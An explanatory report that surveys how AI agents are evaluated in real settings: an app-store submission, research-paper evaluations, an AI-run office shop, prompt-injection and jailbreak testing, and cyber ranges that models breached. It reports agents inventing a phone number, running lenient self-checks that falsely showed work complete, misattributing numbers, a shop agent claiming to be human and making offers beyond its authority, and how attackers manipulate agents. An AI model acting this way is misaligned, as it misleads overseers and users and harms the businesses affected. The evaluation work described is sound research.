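The app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues went beyond a simulated workspace because the agent needed a real company to approve its work. The experiment, CRUX #1, was the first in a planned series. The group chose a simple app because they wanted to test the submission process more than the programming. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, a code-hosting account and an Apple developer account.

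The group first did two dry runs, stopping before submission, and fixed the faults they found in the set-up. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, Apple doesn't let software click through its two-factor login windows, and the group had to approve the app before release. The scaffold also crashed once. The other intervention, over the lost credentials, was avoidable. After asking for help, the agent found an access key in the expected place and continued without signing in, so it had the necessary skill.

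The agent invented the phone number, using a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking for help, and nobody noticed until the group read the logs. It had already asked about the credentials, so it could have asked about the number too. The group had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

Nearly all of the run's roughly $1,000 cost came from checking for Apple's decision. Partway through the wait, the agent passed the checks to secondary agents and began using shorter memory files, without being asked to economise. The cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

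A typical automated benchmark would probably have scored this agent too low. With nobody there to step in, the run would have ended at the first login window or when the scaffold crashed, and counted as a failure. A benchmark of 100 such jobs with three attempts at each would also cost about $300,000 for one model, so designers set smaller budgets and shorter tasks.

But if the benchmark had allowed for those obstacles and checked only whether the app appeared in the store, it would have scored the agent too high. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has formatting errors. Apple's reviewers missed these defects and the invented number, much as the programmers' tests missed the poor documentation in METR's study. They raised no serious objections, so the run gives no evidence of how the agent would have handled a rejection.

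### Incidental obstacles

An agent can fail a run because it lacks an ability or because it met an incidental obstacle. The following cases illustrate the difference.

| What went wrong | Where | What it shows about ability |
|---|---|---|
| A rule required a person | Apple's two-factor login | Nothing |
| The scaffold crashed | The app experiment | Nothing about the model |
| Time ran out | 3.8% of runs in Agents' Last Exam | Unclear for each run, but a small part of all failures |
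| The judge was wrong | 16 of 80 fail verdicts in the ShellBench sample | Nothing |
| The agent lost its credentials | The app experiment | A weakness in memory, which may lie in the model or the scaffold |
| The agent invented a phone number | The app experiment | Poor judgement, since it could have asked |

The third row shows that time limits caused at most a small share of the failures in Agents' Last Exam. If every run that reached the five-hour limit had passed, the average pass rate would have risen by less than four percentage points.

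A tester can often check whether an obstacle caused a failure by removing it and seeing whether the agent then finishes the job. By this test, the problem with the credentials was the cause, because the agent recovered as soon as somebody answered its question. The method is limited because a person who supplies a missing fact or corrects a plan has done part of the job. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even treating the crash as a fault in the infrastructure was a judgement call.

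Scaffolds are harder to classify because an agent can't work without one. On ShellBench, the choice of scaffold usually mattered much less than the choice of model. For a typical model, the best and worst of five scaffolds differed by 8.3 percentage points, while the best and worst models in one scaffold differed by 47.9. Among the five leading models, however, the two gaps were 9.6 and 7.9 points, so the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of its runs in a scaffold called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code.

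The effect can be much larger when a task requires the agent to remember what it has worked out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar environments when the scaffold carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning. The lower score came from the run with the higher reasoning setting, so more reasoning doesn't explain the difference. The first result alone would have greatly understated how much of the benchmark the model could solve.

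Whether to count an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA against an agent depends on the decision being made. A company that wants an agent to file documents on government websites next week should count every CAPTCHA, because the agent will encounter them and fail to file the documents. An app store preparing for many automated submissions should mostly ignore CAPTCHAs, since a person can solve one in seconds and leave the rest to the agent.

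## Open-ended research, where no automatic check exists

For most of the professional tasks described so far, testers could compare an agent's work with a finished human version. An open research question has no such version. Programs can still check much of the work, such as whether an experiment ran or a table adds up, but they can't check decisions about which hypothesis to pursue, what evidence would settle it or when to give up on it. In mathematics a verified proof settles the question, but in other fields a single experiment seldom does.

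It is hard to judge when to give up on an idea. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a right idea 40% of the time and wrongly confirm a wrong one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 14%. A researcher who drops six such ideas, each after one negative result, has a 59% chance of having dropped at least one right idea. If the experiments detected a right idea 95% of the time, that chance would be about 8%. In a real project nobody knows these probabilities, so the researcher has to judge whether an experiment was good enough to justify dropping the idea.

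### Shadow evaluations

One way to grade open-ended research is to submit AI-written papers to a conference for blind review. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If twenty papers each have an independent 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

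In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a group including AISI researchers, was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second, from a group including University of Toronto researchers, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The goal was an alarm that goes off when a change in the data, called distribution shift, makes such a model much less accurate,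 but stays silent when the change is harmless.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. For each question it had six days, $3,000 in API credit for its own running costs, further credit for experiments, a virtual computer and the open web. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a secondary agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form.

The agents did all the engineering unaided. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day (already counted in the six days) and ask for a more readable rewrite. Beforehand, nine of 11 colleagues who answered a survey expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

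The papers' authors nevertheless rejected both results.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

In the first paper, the agent picked its five main traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting typical words, which could make the control look better than it was. In the second, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from experience that those signals don't work, but the agent was wrong to generalise from a handful of failures to every possible signal.

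Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and attribute the rejections to five failings:

- Poor judgement of what a publishable paper requires. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and they mostly replied by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- Too little backtracking. The agent working on the alarm dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then kept to its negative result with more than 100 hours left.
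- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent.
- Instruction drift. The agents stopped following rules they had acknowledged earlier, including the page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers unread.

Team members disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, others faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

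The agents had strengths besides engineering. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents abandoned marketable claims when the data didn't support them.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, the group repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent did better in using a dataset with a real distribution shift, but like the OpenClaw agent, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. Its budgeting mistake was the opposite of the earlier agent's. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly.

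Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this, and also that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Reviewer bias probably doesn't fully explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers, who had no approach of their own to defend, raised many of the same objections. But the AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so their ability to recognise a good one is untested.

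The set-up may have made some failures more likely, because it required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Both models are also older than the current best ones.

### Fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, made the research task more closed by telling agents in advance what a good answer must contain. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and said what a successful follow-up would need. An AI turned their answers into detailed conditions, to which the scientists made 112 edits.

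Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and all the conditions. The work needed only computers, so the physical problems of automated laboratories didn't arise. The agents had no time limit, and the group restarted each one up to five times, stopping earlier if the agent judged its own submission complete.

The conditions fall under three headings. Integrity requires, for example, that the numbers in the paper come from the recorded experiments and that the paper describes the work actually done. Completeness covers the files and records the agent must supply, and sufficiency covers the scientist's criteria for success. Under the main rule, a submission passes only if it meets every condition.

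Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 passed, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of an agent's 15 papers passed each heading, first under the strict rule and then under a looser one that requires meeting 90% of the conditions.

| Agent | Integrity: all / 90% | Completeness: all / 90% | Sufficiency: all / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
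| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The strict rule makes a score of zero very likely. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judgements, and its counts imply roughly 18 integrity conditions and 60 others per submission. An agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 60 conditions would meet them all in only 55% of submissions. GPT-6 Astra did most of what the scientists asked, meeting 84% of the conditions outside integrity, but at that rate it had almost no chance of a perfect score.

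The looser rule doesn't change the result much. At most eight of the 135 papers could have reached 90% on all three headings, even if the groups that passed each heading overlapped as much as possible. Inadequate files or records counted against 128 submissions, and 83 also missed the scientist's scientific targets.

Lee and colleagues didn't grade any human-written papers under these rules, so it is less clear what a good human score would be. Some of the targets may also be unreachable, since nobody has done the research yet. A scientist can ask for a method that needs half as much data without knowing whether one exists.

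The judge was GPT-6 Astra, an AI that was also the best of the nine contestants. It graded every submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if the judge found it met in at least three of the four gradings. When scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them, the judge's verdicts matched all 41 of their points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. On scientific quality and impact, the conditions covered 75% of the scientists' criticisms, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. But the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it is better evidence that the judge notices faults than that it passes sound work.

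When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it was more lenient than the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passing 12 on integrity instead of six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open models third, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't explain that order. The finding that no paper passed everything also depends slightly on the judge. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 52 submissions four times each. Its verdicts on whether a paper passed everything differed for one paper, so it must have passed that paper at least once.

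The logs show some of the same failings seen in the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues read 64 logs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of its schedule. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 experiments were done. In 34 logs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it.

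Longer runs were not associated with better papers. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, had a median run of only 1.3 hours on problems that scientists thought could lead to publications. Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65% of the integrity conditions and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90%, so the newer model might also do better in a shadow evaluation.

### Misattributed numbers

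Lee and colleagues call the submissions that failed on integrity "not honest". Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. Agents failed 52% of the conditions on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced to their source, and only 1% of those on results typed into the code by hand. In a typical case, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320.

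They also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 53 unsupported results, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source there. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed. One paper gave a standard deviation from a different experiment as its method's error.

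This split is weaker evidence against invention than it seems, because the files contain so many values. When the group slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files, so an invented number would usually look misattributed too. Cases like the standard deviation suggest careless reporting, but the four-in-five figure alone can't show how common it is. The reported result is unsupported whether the number was invented or misattributed.

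Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that certifies a number only if the words around it match the labels in the file it came from. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all results, but most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified number isn't necessarily wrong. Programs can increasingly check whether a number came from the right experiment, but not whether the experiment was worth doing.

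### TasteVal

Agents look much better when somebody supplies a score. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results, on eight AI research tasks such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. A run works as follows:

1. The model under test reads the task and describes an experiment in words.
2. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on one processor and reports the result.
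3. The model sees how its solution scored on a practice set and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours by the clock, and the chosen solution gets its final score on data the model never saw.

Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks with the same assistant and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

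compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed for a score / processor hours the model needed for the same score.

If the model ends with the higher score, the comparison uses the expert's final score and all 40 of the expert's hours. A model that reaches that score in about 17 hours has a multiplier of 2.3. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

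The comparison is strict in one respect, since it sets the model's average over several runs against the best human attempt. But a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the results were 2.3 times as good. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. Scores tend to level off late in a run, so a slightly better result can then save many hours, which may explain the difference.

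Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result, whereas the best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions by novelty, and none contained a component that was absent from the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so models were no less novel than people on these tasks by this measure.

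### Comparing the three tests

The tests closed different parts of the work.

| | Shadow evaluations | Into the Unknown | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knew about success | A conference review form | Every condition | A score to raise |
| Feedback during the work | AI reviews | The agent's own checks | A score for each solution |
| Product | A paper | A paper with code and logs | A solution that a program could score |
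| Standard | A leading conference | The scientist's conditions | The best expert attempt on the same budget |

A difference between models can't explain the gap between TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, was nearly as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84.

The fixed agent that ran the experiments doesn't seem to explain it either. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 do its own coding, its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from 0.84. Engineering also wasn't the problem in the shadow evaluations. However, TasteVal didn't require models to write papers, so they couldn't make the reporting errors that caused most Into the Unknown submissions to fail.

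Project length may explain some of the difference. The time limits were similar, at five days for TasteVal and six for the shadow evaluations. But at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for salaries, an expert attempt could have taken at most about 77 hours, while the two NeurIPS papers took months. A longer project involves more decisions about direction. But more time alone would probably not have helped the agents, because two of them left most of their credit unspent.

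Scoring probably matters more. In TasteVal, a score that stops rising shows that an approach has stopped working, and the model never has to decide what counts as evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring rule and the practice scores on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had seen their scores, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against people working under the same conditions.

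If the halving is real, the loss is large but far from total. Even with the score hidden, the models knew what problem to solve and that a score existed, and in almost every run they built their own test. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, had to decide what would make an interesting result. They were also judged by a different standard, that of a publishable paper, which even an expert's best TasteVal solution might not meet.

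### Would checkable tasks be enough to automate AI research?

AI companies hope to automate AI research, but test results conflict on how close they are. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI has automated coding, a major component of AI research, and speeds up everyone who does that research. He cites coding benchmarks and the growing length of the tasks AI can do. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which he considers a reliable proxy for general coding ability. He also says that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems.

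According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Agents have also beaten experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. All three results show useful research work, but the last two had a fixed measure to improve.

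Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that in real research sessions, Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was judged better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's proposal was judged better in 60%. These results are impressive, but they only cover choosing the next step in a project that somebody had already chosen.

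Anthropic also built a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model has to say which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No automatic check exists for this, so the benchmark scores models on how often they agree with experienced researchers. Another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark uses cases on which people agree, so it can't measure judgement where experts disagree, as they may well do about a new idea.

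In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) doubt that improving scores on checkable tasks will be enough to produce broad self-improvement or an explosion in capabilities. They do expect rapid progress wherever success is easy to measure, such as in making AI systems cheaper to run. But research also requires choosing promising hypotheses, backtracking and trying unconventional approaches, and they cite the shadow evaluations as early evidence that agents do these things badly.

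Even if agents learn to do open-ended research well, Narayanan and Kapoor think other bottlenecks may appear, such as limited computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments. Some would be invisible today because nothing depends on them yet. By Amdahl's law, making the rest of the work a hundred times faster would then speed up research as a whole only a little.

It is unclear whether open-ended research is essential to rapid progress, because much of the progress in AI may come from many small, measurable improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had agents improve a training program automatically. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes his view that the agents' adjustments were real but not yet novel research. Some changed numerical settings. The experts in TasteVal also mostly combined known methods, so agents might be able to do a large share of ordinary AI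 research without inventing new ones.

Before agents could do much of this work, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. The researchers considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, which fits the shadow evaluations. But most also predicted that AI systems able to solve the engineering tests of the time would greatly accelerate AI research. On that view, agents could speed up research long before they could run a project alone.

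Forecasts depend heavily on how far skill on checkable tasks carries over. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that experimental skill improves as fast in large, messy projects as on small tasks with quick scores. The test with hidden scores slightly supports that assumption, since older and newer models lost similar proportions of their multipliers. The test doesn't cover skill at choosing problems, which might improve more slowly.

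A list of everything AI researchers do would help show where the gaps are. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* attempts one, rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate them. Epoch AI invites corrections in case it has missed any tasks, which matters because an unlisted task could delay the rest.

The companies have better evidence, but outsiders see little of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says existing benchmarks are insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that the other evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. For example, OpenAI made its claim about the weeks saved in a launch broadcast, and Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of that work in the model's 81-page safety document.

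## Environments with adversaries and other people who respond

Customers, rivals and attackers respond to what an agent does, whereas the answer to a research question stays the same while an agent works on it. Some of these people look for the agent's mistakes, so the cases it meets are no longer a random sample, and its average success rate can be a poor guide to how well it will do.

### Average failure and worst-case failure

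Suppose an agent that runs a shop has one flaw. It pays refund claims worded in a certain way without checking that the customer bought anything. About 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests happens to use that wording. A tester who tries 1,000 random requests has a 37% chance of missing the flaw (0.999^1000). A tester who finds it will report, correctly, that the agent handles 99.9% of ordinary requests properly.

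Once a customer knows the wording that makes the agent fail, they can make it fail whenever they want. If the shop gets 10,000 requests a month and 1% of them use that wording, the agent fails about 110 times instead of 10, even though the agent hasn't changed and the test was accurate for random requests.

An attacker looking for a flaw in a refund agent can easily check each attempt, because the refund either arrives or doesn't. The attacker needs only one success in k attempts (pass@k), while the agent has to get all k right (pass^k). At 10 cents an attempt, finding a 1-in-1,000 flaw by blind trial costs about $100 on average, which is a good investment if each false refund then brings in $50. Every copy of the agent also shares the flaw, whereas a trick that fools one shop assistant may not fool the next. Testers of agents that face attackers should therefore estimate how much it costs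 to find a failure and how often someone could repeat it before anyone noticed.

Fixing flaws one at a time helps less than it seems to. If the agent has ten separate flaws of this size, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to find one. After the shop fixes that flaw, the attacker needs about 111 to find another.

People who mean no harm can also change how often an agent faces a given situation. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.00 and sells for $2.60, and the agent gives 25% off to anyone who asks, which lowers the price to $1.95. While only 5% of customers ask, the shop makes about 57 cents a drink. Once word spreads and 95% ask, it loses about 2 cents a drink. The policy would have looked profitable in a short trial because most customers would not yet have learned about the discount.

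### Claude's office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran into both problems when they had Claude manage an office shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler.

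The employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or give instructions for making harmful substances, which developers train models to refuse. Getting discounts and free goods was much easier. Customers persuaded the agent to issue discount codes, then used them to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

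An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Some of the agent's mistakes had nothing to do with manipulation. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It tried to sell cola for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same cola was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and overnight on March 31 it began claiming to be a person. The shop lost money overall, but the losses from poor business judgment can't be cleanly separated from the losses from being too easily persuaded.

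### What the second phase fixed

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports much better business results with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a required procedure in which the agent researched a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. The quoted prices rose and the quoted delivery times lengthened, but both were more realistic.

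The developers also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which reduced the shop's revenue too. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which is also why three copies of one model were a poor safeguard in the earlier calculation.

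The better profits are weaker evidence of resistance to manipulation than they look, because the model, tools, instructions and customers all changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which accounts for part of the improvement.

People who kept trying still succeeded. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. The agent believed the claim and ended up announcing that a human employee had been elected to run the business. When somebody reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority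 to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal, whom it didn't control, test the agent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock and that it went bankrupt. They tried the set-ups from both phases, so the bankruptcy doesn't necessarily count against the improved one. Still, these newcomers brought fresh ideas and did far more damage than the office staff were doing by then.

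### Andon Labs' later businesses

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. In April it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model. The agent manages human staff, and *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in August it decided to dismiss one of them. According to Slashdot, a visitor in September found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast. Andon Labs also gave an agent the lease, a budget and full authority over operations at a café in Stockholm. The café had a better start, and *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that business was brisk after two weeks.

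It is hard to draw conclusions about agents from either business. Press coverage may have brought customers to the café, and many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months. Barmann suspects that the San Francisco shop exists mainly to advertise Andon Labs, in which case profit is a poor measure of the agent's performance. A fairer test would compare the agent with a person running a similar shop on the same budget. Neither outcome is evidence about manipulation, because a shop without customers loses money even if nobody manipulates the agent.

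### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Unlike the shop's customers, an attacker can also manipulate an agent without talking to it, by putting instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent may read. This is called prompt injection. The agent receives its user's request and the attacker's instructions through the same channel, as text, and has to work out which to obey. It may treat "send me the customer list" in a supplier's invoice as part of its task, where a person would be suspicious.

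Testers measure resistance to attacks in two ways that can give very different results. In a fixed test, they run a prepared list of attacks and count how many succeed. In an adaptive test, attackers who know the defence revise their attacks after seeing what fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defences against hidden instructions and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

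Those defences are more than a year old, and current agents may resist attacks better. But the gap exists because an attacker can try many times and learn from each failure, and that is still true.

OpenAI recently tested its models for related weaknesses. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors conversations and restricts accounts it considers risky, which makes repeated attempts harder.

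OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives results for tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour in agents that operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. An automatic review of its actions lowered its rate to 1.8%. These tasks are harder than a random sample of office work, so they are closer to worst-case testing. But neither they nor the jailbreak tests measure the effect of hidden instructions separately. A low score on them also doesn't show how an agent would handle an attacker who revises the attack after each refusal. The phishing emails in some of ShellBench's workspaces don't test this either.

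### From staged hacking puzzles to company networks

An agent has the advantage when it is the attacker. It needs only one way in, it can often tell whether an attempt has worked, and in a test a failed attempt has few consequences. Hacking is also the clearest case in which success on closed tasks was followed by success in harder settings.

Testers began with staged puzzles, in which the designer plants a weakness and hides a flag behind it. AISI has used 95 of them to test leading models since 2023. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles on average and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

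Other public tests became too easy more quickly. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. But he thought testers were still "very far away" from measuring whether an agent could do something dangerous in a real environment.

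Cyber ranges come closer. They are simulated networks of computers and services in which an agent has to get from a first point of access to a final goal. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Its 32 steps take a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of its ten runs. A later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed an industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could easily be luck.

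Small improvements on each step can nevertheless raise scores on a long chain very quickly. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 99.7% would raise the share of finished runs from 30% to about 90%.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant any route to the goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the design had also been through a security review. An agent therefore had to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about.

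On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

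The result is strong evidence for transfer. A sceptic could have said that agents were good at puzzles because they had learned what puzzle designers tend to hide, and that explanation doesn't work for a network where nobody had hidden anything. Three conditions limit what follows from it:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test therefore measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do.
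- Nobody was defending the network. An agent could make as much noise as it liked for five hours without anyone locking it out.
- A setup error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain the difference between the models, but it may have made the range easier for all of them.

Zero Energy was open in that nobody had laid out a path, but closed in most other respects. The goal was fixed, the network didn't change unexpectedly, and no opponent responded.

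### Real software and defended networks

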